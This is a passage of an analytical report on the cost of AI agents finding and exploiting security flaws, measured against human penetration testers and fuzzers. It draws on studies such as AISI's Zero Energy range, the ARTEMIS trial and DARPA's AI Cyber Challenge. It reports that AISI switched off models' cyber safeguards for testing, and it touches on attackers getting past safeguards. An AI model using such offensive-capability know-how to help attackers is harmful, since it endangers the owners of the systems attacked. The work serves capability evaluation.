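Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to look for unknown flaws in widely used software. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes about a thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The runs cost under $20,000 in total and uncovered a 27-year-old flaw that could let a remote attacker crash a machine, along with several dozen other findings.

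The run that found the old flaw cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues warn that this number "only makes sense with full hindsight". An attacker who wanted only that flaw should count the whole search, which cost nearly $20,000. For an attacker who could use any of the findings, the cost of each was far lower. If there were 40, for example, each cost less than $500. A similar search of FFmpeg, a video-processing library, took several hundred runs, cost about $10,000 and found several important vulnerabilities.

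Neither average predicts what the next search would cost. Irregular repeated the same challenge, but Anthropic's researchers asked each agent to look at a different file so the agents wouldn't find the same flaw hundreds of times. Another thousand runs would search the same code after the first thousand had already found the easier flaws.

The totals exclude what Anthropic paid professional security contractors to check reports before sending them to the software's maintainers, so the full cost per finding is unknown. Checking may have been cheaper here than in the Firefox campaign, where human labour could account for most of the cost. Most of the flaws found in these runs were memory errors, which software can confirm automatically, and the contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports they reviewed.

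The flaw's age suggests that people would not have found it easily, but doesn't measure how much it would have cost them to find it. Experts may have spent thousands of hours examining that code over those 27 years, or almost none. To compare the costs, researchers would need to know how many hours experts had spent, or would have to pay experts to search the same files.

### A simulated corporate network for $168

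In December 2026 AISI, the British government institute, reported a much more reliable attack. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test on a cyber range, which is a simulated network built for practising attacks. Zero Energy is the institute's hardest range so far, and its designers didn't plant a way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the costs for three OpenAI models:

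| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-5.6 Sol had a lower success rate than the other two models, which both solved the range every time. Success rate therefore can't distinguish between those two, but the newer one's median cost was 61% lower.

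When every run succeeds, the expected cost per success is the mean cost of a run. The published $168 is a median, and a few long runs could make the mean higher. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, but using that cost as the headline figure would repeat the hindsight error Carlini and colleagues warned about.

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test and says the results don't reflect how the models perform in public use, with safeguards on. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. All three conditions probably made the attack cheaper than it would be against a similar real company. An attacker using the public version would have to get past the safeguards, and defenders who noticed the intrusion could end a run or force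 the attacker to start again. The $168 is best read as the price of compromising an unmonitored copy of a well-built network with a head start.

### How the spending limit changes the price

All these figures depend on how long evaluators let a run continue. Evaluators used to lose little by stopping early, because most models soon got stuck. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that this changed around November 2025. Working with Irregular, AISI found that recent models could make productive use of 10 to 50 times the usual token budgets. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens per attempt. At the lower limit, those tasks would have had no successes, and so no finite cost per success.

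Runs with larger budgets were still cheap. At AISI's 50-million limit, a run cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Irregular allowed 1,000 steps, and most of its challenges cost up to $20 per run, but a few harder ones cost nearly $100.

AISI's success rates rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled, so success grows much more slowly than spending. In the institute's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. If every run used its full allowance, a success would take an average of 40 million tokens at the lower limit and about 167 million at the higher one. The real difference would be smaller because successful runs stop early, but the limit that best shows what a model can do may not be the cheapest one for an attacker.

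AISI and Irregular found that on difficult challenges, the cost per success first fell and then rose as the limit increased. Almost every run ends before it can succeed when the limit is very low, but when it is very high, evaluators pay for long runs in which the model has already made a fatal mistake. Raising the limit reduces the average cost per success only while each additional success costs less than the current average.

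Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) provide figures for the rising part of this curve in *Beyond Success Rate*. They tested DeepSeek v4 Flash, a cheap open model, three times on each of 39 hacking challenges, then calculated what would have happened under a lower spending limit.

| Limit per run | Success rate | Total cost | Successful runs | Expected cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.80 | 76.1% | $30.43 | 89 | $0.34 |
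| $2.10 | 86.4% | $48.88 | 101 | $0.48 |

The last two columns are calculated from the published success rates and totals. Kassianik and colleagues give $1.03 and $1.45 per solved challenge, because they divide the cost of all three rounds by the average number solved in one. By either calculation, the additional successes were much more expensive than the average. The higher limit added 12 successful runs for $18.45, or about $1.54 per successful run.

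An evaluator who tests only one spending limit per run will usually overstate what a well-informed attacker would pay, since the attacker can choose the limit with the lowest expected cost per success. In Irregular's network challenge, for example, successful runs cost $7 on average and failed runs about $42. If all the successes had come within the first $15, stopping every run at that point would have cut the expected cost per success from $965 to about $350. Publishing the cost per success at several limits would let readers see how much the limit affects it.

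Attackers can also modify the agent before they use it. Wei reports in *The “Bubble” of Risk* that less than $36 of computing time improved an agent's performance on a set of hacking exercises by more than 40%. The underlying paper, *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025), plots performance against cost for different ways of dividing a budget between improving the agent and running it, to show which works best at each budget. The results differed between environments that reset after each attempt and those where earlier actions persist, so the paper recommends assessing the two separately.

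The cost of improving an agent can be spread over many attacks. The $36 adds $36 to the cost of a single success, but only 36 cents to the cost of each success if there are a hundred. A test of an unmodified agent may therefore overstate the cost for a skilled group that attacks many targets. It may also understate the cost for a novice who can't reproduce the evaluators' software.

The evidence of gains from larger budgets comes mainly from security tasks. AISI notes that METR's results suggest these gains may not continue for all software engineering tasks, and that its own samples were too small to estimate exact success rates.

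### Affordability, trends and the missing comparator

These prices are good evidence of what attackers can afford. A group with a few thousand dollars could pay for the repeated attempts behind Irregular's $965 figure or for many runs like those on Zero Energy. Being able to afford many attempts matters less when a failed one would alert the target.

Prices can also show how models compare and how quickly costs change, provided the models do the same work. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared costs on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, compared with $6.12 for the open model GLM-5.2. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, compared with $0.28 for the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro. The comparison is fair for those tasks but leaves out any that only the more expensive model could solve reliably. On a simulated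 corporate network, for example, a run cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and about $85 with Opus 4.5, but DeepSeek didn't get as far.

Refusals can distort the comparison even more. In the tests by Kassianik and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest cost per solved challenge, at $0.42. It refused 106 of 117 attempts, which cost almost nothing, and succeeded in the other 11. An attacker could not have bought solutions to the remaining challenges at that price.

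The cost of completing the same task has fallen steeply. Xiao and colleagues found that successive Claude models needed fewer tokens for a successful smart-contract exploit, with a decline over about six months that they give as 70.2% in one place and 65.8% in another. *The falling cost of a hack*, by Xint, a company that sells AI security testing, follows a single critical flaw in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. None of the generally available models that Xint tried in May could find the flaw, but one found it for $43 in July and another for $4 in September. One flaw can't establish a general rate of decline, and Xint already knew the software was vulnerable, so the $4 excludes the cost of searching elsewhere.

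None of these figures gives the incremental cost over a non-AI alternative. Suppose the OpenBSD search cost exactly $20,000 and produced 40 findings, an average of $500 each. Anthropic's data would be the same in each of the following three cases. If no other method could have found any of the flaws at any price, the incremental cost is also $500 each. If experts with conventional tools would have found 30 of them for $5,000, AI added 10 for another $15,000, or $1,500 each. If the experts could have found all 40 for $10,000, the AI search cost $10,000 more and found nothing extra.

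## A direct comparison with human penetration testers

To fill in the formula, researchers need people and AI agents to work on the same target, and they need to know the cost of each. The ARTEMIS study, *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, comes close to this. In 2025 Justin Lin and colleagues at Stanford University, Carnegie Mellon University and the company Gray Swan AI had ten professional testers and several AI agents test the same live university network, and recorded what each found.

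### The network, the testers and the agents

The network had about 8,000 machines in 12 sections, five of which were reachable only through the university's private connection. Everyone started with an ordinary student account. The researchers planted no flaws, and the university already scanned for known vulnerabilities every month and set deadlines for fixing them.

Lin and colleagues recruited the professionals through referrals and security communities. They paid each a flat $2,000 and asked for at least ten hours of work. Most testers held professional certifications, and several had found serious flaws in applications with more than 500,000 users.

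ARTEMIS is a harness in which one model acts as supervisor, assigns tasks to other agents, and passes their findings to a module that tries to reproduce each one before submitting it. The researchers ran two versions. One used OpenAI's GPT-5 throughout. The other, a mixed version, used five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as supervisors, and Claude Sonnet 4 for the other agents. Both ran for 16 hours, but the researchers counted only findings from the first ten, to match the human testers' time.

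Six existing agents also took part. Claude Code and MAPTA refused the task and Incalmo stalled, so all three found nothing. Codex stopped after less than 20 minutes and the two CyAgent versions after just under two hours, with four valid findings each.

### Scoring and results

The researchers scored each valid finding for technical complexity and severity, then added up the scores:

- If the tester exploited the flaw, complexity = difficulty of detection + difficulty of exploitation.
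- If the tester only verified the flaw, complexity = difficulty of detection − 0.2 × difficulty of exploitation.
- Severity adds 8 points for a critical flaw, 5 for high, 3 for medium, 2 for low and 1 for informational.

Detection difficulty and exploitation difficulty are each scored from 1 to 10. For example, a factory-set password on a server's remote controller rated 3 for detection, 3 for exploitation and critical for severity. A tester who logged in with it earned 14 points, compared with the 10.4 they would have earned for only confirming the flaw.

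| Participant | Valid findings | Valid share of reports | Severity | Complexity | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 13 | 100% | 44 | 67.4 | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS, mixed | 9 | 82% | 54 | 41.2 | 95.2 |
| P2 | 8 | 100% | 45 | 45.0 | 90.0 |
| P4 | 13 | 100% | 64 | 21.8 | 85.8 |
| P5 | 7 | 100% | 41 | 27.4 | 68.4 |
| P3 | 7 | 100% | 39 | 26.0 | 65.0 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 6 | 55% | 29 | 24.2 | 53.2 |
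| P8 | 4 | 100% | 29 | 24.0 | 53.0 |
| P9 | 5 | 83% | 24 | 24.0 | 48.0 |
| P10 | 6 | 100% | 26 | 13.0 | 39.0 |
| P6 | 3 | 75% | 18 | 8.4 | 26.4 |
| P7 | 3 | 100% | 13 | 12.4 | 25.4 |

The mixed version outscored nine of the ten professionals and cost $59 an hour. The GPT-5 version outscored five and cost $18 an hour. Security Boulevard's *For $18 an Hour Stanford’s AI Agent Bested Most Human Pen Testers* (2025) wrongly attributes the GPT-5 version's price and the mixed version's result to a single agent.

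P4 found as many flaws as P1 and more serious ones, but came fourth because most of P4's findings were outdated software that P4 verified without exploiting. The ranking therefore depends heavily on how much an exploit adds to the score.

The agents and the people often found different flaws. Together the ten professionals found 49 distinct flaws, most of which only one or two of them noticed. Both ARTEMIS versions got into an old server controller from the command line. No human reached it, because modern browsers wouldn't load its outdated web page. P1 found 13 flaws and the mixed version found nine, but P1 missed at least one of those nine, so an actor who used both would have found more than 13.

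Lin and colleagues also gave the GPT-5 version hints about four flaws that people had found but it had missed. It found each one with at least one level of hint, which suggests that its main weakness was failing to notice promising leads rather than failing to exploit them.

### The incremental cost of the best human

Lin and colleagues compared hourly costs but did not calculate an incremental cost per finding. The last two columns below are calculated from their published costs and counts, with P1 as the human tester.

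| Option | Cost | Valid findings | Average cost per finding | Incremental cost per finding over the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | $291 | 6 | $49 | $49 (over doing nothing) |
| ARTEMIS, mixed | $944 | 9 | $105 | $218 |
| P1, at the study fee | $2,000 | 13 | $154 | $264 |

On these figures, the GPT-5 version is the best choice for an actor willing to pay between $49 and $218 per finding. The mixed version, which made the headlines, is best only between $218 and $264, and P1 is best above that.

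P1's work can also be priced by salary instead of at the $2,000 fee. Lin and colleagues cite an average US salary for penetration testers of $125,034 a year, or about $60 an hour. At that rate, P1's ten hours cost $600, which is $344 less than the mixed version, and P1 finds four more flaws.

The GPT-5 version isn't the best choice at any finding value either. It is worth running only if a finding is worth at least $49, and P1 is the better choice whenever a finding is worth more than $44. Only an actor who couldn't afford $600 would still have a reason to use the GPT-5 version.

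Both prices are valid, but they cover different things. The fee is what the researchers paid for a one-off job, while the salary figure is what an employer pays for ten hours of an existing employee's time, before benefits, recruitment and idle time. P1 stops dominating the mixed version once an hour of P1's time costs more than about $94. At $150 an hour, which *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* assumes for a junior tester, P1's four extra findings would cost $139 each.

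### How the result reverses

Only one of P1's 13 findings was critical and six were of low severity, while five of the mixed version's nine were critical. When findings are scored by severity instead of counted, the mixed version gets 54 points and P1 gets 44. At the study fee, the agent then scores higher than P1 without costing more.

That conclusion depends on comparing the agent with P1. P4 also had 13 valid findings and scored 64 for severity. P4's itemised findings in the study's appendix add up to 72, which would widen the lead. The table compares the mixed version, at $944, with P1 and P4.

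| Measure of results | Human tester | Human's result | Agent's result | If the human costs $2,000 | If the human costs $600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid findings | P1 or P4 | 13 | 9 | Human adds findings at $264 each | Agent is dominated |
| Severity points | P1 | 44 | 54 | Human is dominated | Agent adds points at $34 each |
| Severity points | P4 | 64 | 54 | Human adds points at $106 each | Agent is dominated |
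| Total score | P1 | 111.4 | 95.2 | Human adds points at $65 each | Agent is dominated |
| Total score | P4 | 85.8 | 95.2 | Human is dominated | Agent adds points at $37 each |

The same ten hours of testing produced every row. The reversals come from the evaluator's choice of price, measure and person, so recruiting a hundred testers instead of ten would not remove them. The evaluator has to justify those choices by saying who the actor is. A defender who must fix every flaw has some reason to count them all, while an attacker who wants control of a server cares mainly about the critical ones. A company with testers on its staff pays about $600, and a buyer who needs one job done pays closer to $2,000.

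### Biases in the comparison

The agents' costs cover all 16 hours of their runs, but their findings come only from the first ten. If the mixed version spent money at a steady rate, its first ten hours cost about $590. P1, at $600, then no longer strictly dominates it, but P1's four extra findings are still easily worth the additional $10. With P1 priced at the study fee, the same correction raises the cost of each extra finding from $264 to $352.

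The agents' costs also leave out supervision. A computer science student on the research team watched each agent at all times, ready to stop it, and a member of the IT department monitored the network. If one watcher were paid $25 an hour, 16 hours of supervision would add $400 and more than double the cost of the GPT-5 version. A company testing its own systems would probably want that supervision, but a criminal might do without it. Leaving it out therefore understates the cost of AI for defenders, but not necessarily for attackers.

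Someone also had to check the reports. Five of the GPT-5 version's 11 were invalid or duplicates. In one typical error, ARTEMIS reported a successful login when the site had sent it back to the login page. If each report takes an hour to check at $60, the GPT-5 version's average cost per finding rises from $49 to $159. Each additional finding gained by switching from the GPT-5 version to the mixed one still costs $218, because both submitted 11 reports and so cost the same to check.

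P1 and P4 were the best of ten testers, which nobody could have known when hiring them. The average tester had 6.9 valid findings. If that tester costs $2,000, the mixed version finds more for less money. If the tester costs $600, the mixed version is more expensive, but its additional findings cost only about $164 each. Professional records would have helped a buyer only a little. Four of the ten testers had found critical flaws in applications with at least 500,000 users, and they had 13, 13, 7 and 5 valid findings in this test.

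Hindsight flatters the AI side as well, since the mixed version was the best of eight AI configurations.

P1 also had the advantage of doing a significant amount of reconnaissance on the public part of the network before receiving the machine the researchers provided. P1's cost does not include that time, and six hours of it at $60 an hour would raise the cost above the mixed version's.

The agent may also have had an advantage. In an appendix, Lin and colleagues compare ARTEMIS's approach with P2's and say they used that analysis to design the second version of the harness. If they scored that version, the agent benefited from the human testers' work on the same network.

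The researchers acknowledge that the sample was too small for meaningful statistical tests. The comparison was 13 findings against nine, so a change of two in either count would greatly change the incremental cost. If P1 had found 11, for example, each extra finding would have cost $528 at the study fee.

Because the network was scanned monthly, the flaws that people and agents found were those that scanning had missed or that staff had not yet fixed. The study therefore can't show how either would compare with a scanner on a neglected network. By the study's ratings, a vulnerability scanner could have detected ten of P4's 13 findings, so a good part of what the professionals were paid to find may have been known flaws awaiting repair.

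Conditions were also easier than in a real attack. The IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked. Each side had only ten hours, while most penetration tests last one to two weeks. The shorter time may favour whichever side finds the easy flaws first.

The models used in ARTEMIS are now more than a year old. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes hacking challenges that people struggled with in 2025, even with eight hours and the best chatbots available that August. Users with no security expertise can now solve all of them with AI agents. The human results from ARTEMIS may still be a useful baseline, but its AI costs and findings are a poor guide to current models.

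### Irregular's web challenges

*Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, by Wiz Research and Irregular, is a smaller comparison with a similar gap in its human data. The two security companies built ten websites, each with a flaw modelled on one from a real company, and tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on them. An experienced penetration tester had already solved all ten. The models solved nine, at an expected cost per success of under $1 for six and $1 to $10 for the other three.

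Eight of the original flaws had earned bounties of $2,000 to $27,500, which companies pay to outsiders who report flaws. A bounty reflects what the flaw was worth to the company, and the hunter who earned it had to find a vulnerable site first, so comparing a $27,500 bounty with an AI cost of under $10 is misleading. The models started on a site already known to contain a flaw. When they had to search the whole domain that hosted the challenges, they solved fewer of them and each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much.

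A fairer comparison is with the tester who solved all ten challenges, but Wiz Research and Irregular give no hours or fee for that work. If it took ten hours at $60 an hour, the tester would cost $600. The nine AI successes cost at most $36 in total, so using AI would save about $564 but miss one flaw the tester found. The actual saving would be slightly smaller, because the expected cost per success leaves out the runs on the unsolved challenge.

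The unsolved challenge required looking for leaked passwords in the target company's public code, and the models never looked there. The human tester recognised dead ends sooner and switched to a different approach.

The same difference decided the outcome of Wiz's investigation into how a real attacker had got into a customer's system. An AI agent made about 500 tool calls over an hour and found nothing. A human investigator then ran a wider search and found the way in after about five minutes of work, which would cost $5 at $60 an hour. The comparison was not quite equal, because the agent had started from three directories found by an earlier, narrower search and stayed focused on them, while the human had watched it fail and knew to look elsewhere.

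### Trials from 2026

Later tests have more participants or newer models, but their estimates of the cost of human work are no more reliable. *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (2026) reports that an AI system cost $109 across 54 hacking challenges, compared with $17,218 for equivalent human labour, which the paper gives as a 156-fold reduction. The human figure is completion time multiplied by €45 an hour. It implies about 355 hours of work, and nobody has shown that an attacker would have paid for those hours.

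Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, ran AI agents alongside a live 24-hour university contest with 95 contestants. The best agent cost $96.32 and scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, enough for second place. It was the best of 12 configurations, so the hindsight problem applies here too. There is no cost figure for the human teams, and 41 of the contestants had an AI assistant, so the human results are partly a post-AI baseline. Most of those 41 were undergraduates, and 17 of them had never entered such a contest. The result can change against stronger opponents. Pogorelec (2026), in *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*, reports that AI-assisted teams were faster on the training platform Hack The Box, but the top human team solved more challenges.

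Audit contests, in which a sponsor pays outsiders to find flaws in a smart contract before criminals do, provide a real market price. *Shuttle* (2026) describes one that ended in November 2026 with 896 entrants, a $50,000 prize pool and 72 confirmed flaws of high or medium severity. An AI workflow found 34 of them, came third and won $1,136. On other projects, a run of the workflow cost $4.92. If the contest run cost about the same, a sponsor who had used only the workflow would have saved nearly $50,000 but missed 38 flaws, a saving of about $1,316 per missed flaw.

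The people who ran the workflow also filtered and verified its findings, and that work has no published price. Including it would make little difference to the sponsor. If the work took 40 hours at $60 an hour, the saving would fall only to about $1,250 per flaw.

The prize pool is a poor measure of what the human work cost, though. It comes to $56 per entrant, less than one hour's pay at $60 an hour. Most entrants worked for a chance at a prize, and an attacker can't run a public contest to get the same cheap labour. Some entrants may also have used AI.

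A randomised trial avoids much of the argument about testers' pay. *Beyond Automation* (2026) paired 40 testers by experience and randomly chose one of each pair to use an AI assistant. All of them worked for eight hours on identical copies of a network. Because both groups work the same hours, their wages cancel out when one group's cost is subtracted from the other's. The incremental cost per additional finding is then the bill for the model divided by the difference in findings, whether an hour of a tester's time costs $60 or $200. A randomised trial also uses the average of a group as its baseline instead of the best human.

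That design measures how much AI helps a tester, not whether it can replace one. When the researchers ran the same AI system without a person, it failed to gain access to any internal machine. The system used DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a cheap model, so its failure doesn't conflict with GPT-6.2 Astra's success on AISI's simulated network.

### What a human baseline should report

Research on AI security agents still rarely compares them with humans. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), a survey of this research, found that 12% of the papers it covered compared their system with humans and 36% with non-AI tools.

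Researchers often report a human baseline without saying how long people worked, so readers can't estimate what the results cost. *HumanVQA* (2026) examined 101 benchmarks for models that interpret images. Of the 49 with a human baseline, 47 gave a score but only one stated a time limit.

The reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) was written for chemical and biological evaluations, but its requirements for human baselines suit security equally well. Evaluators should report the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited, the conditions and resources they had, their results, and any differences from the AI's test. An evaluator without a human baseline should explain why and offer another reference point, such as expert judgement. Developers' reports did not yet fully meet the standard when it appeared. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark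 evaluations?* (2025) compared three reports on leading models from spring 2025 with the standard and found noticeable differences.

The ARTEMIS study does well by these criteria. It describes each tester's qualifications, explains the recruitment and lists every finding, so outsiders can recalculate its results. A cost comparison needs more detail, especially the hours each person worked, including any preparation, and the time staff spent supervising agents and checking reports.

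Publishing the hours a human needs is more useful than publishing a single cost, because readers can apply their own hourly rate. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a Lyptus Research study that used ten security professionals to measure tasks in hours. It found that Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex had a 50% success rate on tasks that take an expert about three hours. Three hours of expert work costs $180 at the salary rate in the ARTEMIS study, or $600 at the $200 an hour implied by that study's fee for ten hours of work.

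## Comparisons with fuzzers and other conventional tools

A human tester costs about as much in the tenth hour as in the first. A fuzzer costs most before it starts, because someone has to connect it to the target software, and then runs on cheap machine time. Microsoft's *Equation of a Fuzzing Curve* splits the bill into three parts, which come to:

total cost = set-up cost + (cost per test input × number of inputs) + (handling cost per bug × number of bugs)

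Handling a bug means sorting, reporting and fixing it, but an attacker can skip the fixing. The hourly price of machine time stays the same, but each hour tends to yield fewer new bugs than the one before.

### The exponential cost of new findings

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, measured how quickly the returns from adding machines fall by running two popular fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. Finding the same flaws twice as fast took twice as many machines, but finding more flaws in the same time took exponentially more. For example, if one extra flaw requires twice as many machines, a second requires four times as many and a third eight times as many.

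A simple model of random testing helps to explain this:

expected flaws found after n inputs = Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ]

Here pᵢ is the chance that one random input triggers flaw i, and the sum covers every flaw in the program. A flaw that one input in a thousand triggers turns up almost at once, while a one-in-a-billion flaw takes a million times as long. The common flaws turn up first, leaving the rare ones. If each remaining flaw is half as likely to turn up as the one before, it takes about twice as many inputs to find.

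Böhme and Falk estimated the effect of extra machines, rather than renting them, by dividing the times recorded in long runs by the number of machines. This assumes that machines share work perfectly. Real clusters don't, so the true costs would be higher. The pattern also varied between programs. On the network analyser Wireshark, 64 machines covered no more code in 45 minutes than eight did.

They illustrate the consequences for security with a hypothetical case. Google fuzzes its software on 25,000 machines until it stops finding bugs, then uses 2.5 million machines for a month and finds and fixes another five critical bugs. An attacker with the same fuzzer would then need at least 250 million machines to find five more in a month.

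The average cost per finding can hide a rising marginal cost. Suppose, ignoring handling costs, that a fuzzer costs $1,000 to set up, the first flaw takes $10 of machine time, and each further flaw requires doubling the total machine time.

| Flaws found | Machine time so far | Total cost | Average cost per finding | Cost of the next flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 | $1,010 | $1,010 | $10 |
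| 6 | $320 | $1,320 | $220 | $320 |
| 8 | $1,280 | $2,280 | $285 | $1,280 |
| 10 | $5,120 | $6,120 | $612 | $5,120 |
| 12 | $20,480 | $21,480 | $1,790 | $20,480 |

Finding the next flaw always takes the fuzzer as much machine time as the whole search so far. After eight flaws, an AI agent that found a new one for $600 would look about twice as expensive as the fuzzer, whose average is $285 per flaw. But the fuzzer's next flaw would cost $1,280, so the agent is less than half the price. On software that nobody had fuzzed, the same agent would be poor value for anyone with a fuzzer already set up, because the fuzzer would find the first six flaws for $320 in total.

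The British institute found that AI agents also have diminishing returns as their token budgets rise, so a comparison between an agent and a fuzzer depends on how much compute each has already used.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

The largest set of results for AI systems and a fuzzer on the same code comes from the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. In the 2025 final, seven teams' systems worked for about 143 hours without human help on open-source programs containing 63 planted flaws. Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for language models.

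DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives an average cost of about $152 per competition task and contrasts it with bug bounties, which range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Contest Develops AI Tools to Find and Patch Dangerous IT Flaws* reported the $152 as the average cost of finding and patching a vulnerability. It covers less than that. Carney, in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, defines it as the cost per task success, and a success could be any one of four things:

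- an input that triggers a flaw
- a patch
- an assessment of a bug report
- a bundle linking these for one flaw

A team that found a flaw, patched it and linked the two therefore had three successes, which would cost $456 at the average rate.

The $152 figure is also hard to reconcile with the published counts. The teams spent $359,000, which at $152 per success would mean about 2,360 successes. *SoK*, an analysis of the whole competition (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), lists only 590 submissions after excluding duplicates, and some of those were wrong. That works out to about $608 per submission. Duplicates might explain the gap, since one system produced more than 1,200 triggering inputs for a single flaw before crashing.

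Together the teams found 54 of the planted flaws and, by DARPA's count, 18 real ones. The cost was about $5,000 per distinct flaw. A single buyer would pay less per flaw, because the seven teams often found the same flaws and the money also paid for patches.

The next table divides each team's spending by the number of flaws it proved, calculated from Zhang and colleagues' figures.

| Team | Total spending | Spent on language models | Flaws proved | Spending per flaw |
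|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | $103,300 | $29,400 | 43 | $2,402 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | $39,800 | $1,100 | 41 | $971 |
| Theori | $31,800 | $11,500 | 34 | $935 |
| Trail of Bits | $39,600 | $21,100 | 28 | $1,414 |
| Shellphish | $57,800 | $2,900 | 28 | $2,064 |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | $75,400 | $12,200 | 28 | $2,693 |
| Lacrosse | $7,800 | $600 | 1 | $7,800 |

Team Atlanta won the competition, but 42-b3yond-6ug found only two fewer flaws while spending less than 40% as much. 42-b3yond-6ug relied mainly on conventional fuzzing and program analysis to search for flaws. It used language models for supporting tasks, such as writing starting inputs for the fuzzer, and spent under 3% of its money on them. On these totals, Team Atlanta's two extra flaws cost almost $32,000 each. The comparison is rough because Team Atlanta's spending also produced many more patches, and the systems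 from Trail of Bits and Theori stopped working partway through.

The cost comparison also depends on the unit used. Trail of Bits (2025) reports a cost of $181 per competition point. The team 42-b3yond-6ug paid about $379 per point, more than twice as much, although its cost per flaw was almost a third lower. Patches earned more points than flaws did, and a bug had disrupted 42-b3yond-6ug's patch submissions.

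Zhang and colleagues also ran an ordinary fuzzer on the planted flaws. It found 30 of the 40 in C programs but only four of the 23 in Java programs, or 34 of 63 overall. The runs took 8,906 hours of processor time, for which the researchers give no cost. At an assumed five cents an hour, they would cost about $445, or $13 per flaw found.

The $13 figure is biased in the fuzzer's favour. The researchers ran the fuzzer only on entry points that led to a planted flaw, and gave it credit if any of three attempts succeeded. The competing systems had to choose among as many as 50 entry points per project and also write patches. The organisers supplied the code that connects a fuzzer to each program, so the $13 leaves out most of the set-up cost.

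The competing systems found 22 flaws that the fuzzer missed, 14 of them in Java. Many required an input in a complicated format, such as a valid PDF, which random changes rarely produce. Zhang and colleagues mainly credit the language models for finding these. Dividing the whole $359,000 among the 22 flaws gives about $16,300 each. This is a very high upper estimate because the total also covers duplicated work and patches.

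Costs have fallen far since then. *FuzzingBrain V2* (2026) describes a later system that found 36 of 40 flaws from the competition for $1,785.60, or about $50 per flaw found. Like DARPA's figure, this is an average reported without a fuzzer's cost for comparison.

### Where nobody priced the tool

In *Revelio*, Hou, Wang and colleagues tested an AI system on nine open-source projects that the OSS-Fuzz service fuzzes continuously. A cheap model read every file and listed suspected flaws, then a stronger model tried to write an input that triggered each one. The scan cost about $300, or $18 to $46 per project, and found 19 potential flaws. The researchers confirmed 14 by hand, so each confirmed flaw cost about $21, not counting that check.

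The Revelio paper doesn't give the cost of the earlier fuzzing, but that figure isn't needed to compare fuzzing alone with fuzzing plus Revelio. The fuzzing had already happened, so its cost is the same in both cases and cancels out, as the testers' wages did in the randomised trial. The $21 is therefore a reasonable estimate of what each flaw cost on top of existing fuzzing.

Revelio's results can't show that it is cheaper than a fuzzer. Maintainers had already fixed flaws that fuzzers found in these projects, and nobody knows how many of those Revelio would have caught. Nobody spent another $300 on fuzzing the same code either, though Böhme and Falk's results suggest that it would have found little. A new method is most likely to look cheap compared with more fuzzing when the software has already been heavily fuzzed.

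In *Agentic Fuzzing*, Park and Yun (2026) matched budgets in dollars, but only between AI systems. They gave several designs about $1,000 each to search Chrome's V8 engine, using old bugs as clues. Each design found between two and eight bugs, at about $125 to $500 per bug. When two of the designs instead worked from the same 100 old bugs, the simpler one found eight bugs for $1,189 and the more elaborate one found nine for $2,846. The more elaborate design spent $1,657 more to find one more bug, about 11 times the simpler design's average cost per bug.

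Park and Yun did not run a conventional fuzzer on the same $1,000 budget. They argue that fuzzers struggle to find the logic errors their study targeted, because such errors often don't cause a crash. That is plausible, but V8's own fuzzers had found one of the bugs a day before Park and Yun reported it.

Studies that run a fuzzer alongside AI often give both the same amount of time rather than the same budget. *FunFuzz* (2026) describes a comparison in which every fuzzer ran for 24 hours, but those based on language models also used a data-centre graphics processor. If a processor core costs five cents an hour and the graphics processor costs $2 an hour, a day on one core costs $1.20 and the graphics processor adds $48. The fuzzers based on language models would then cost about 40 times as much to run for the same time. *SDLLMFuzz* (2026) matches hardware as well as time, and measures bugs,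 speed and code coverage but not cost.

### Overlapping findings

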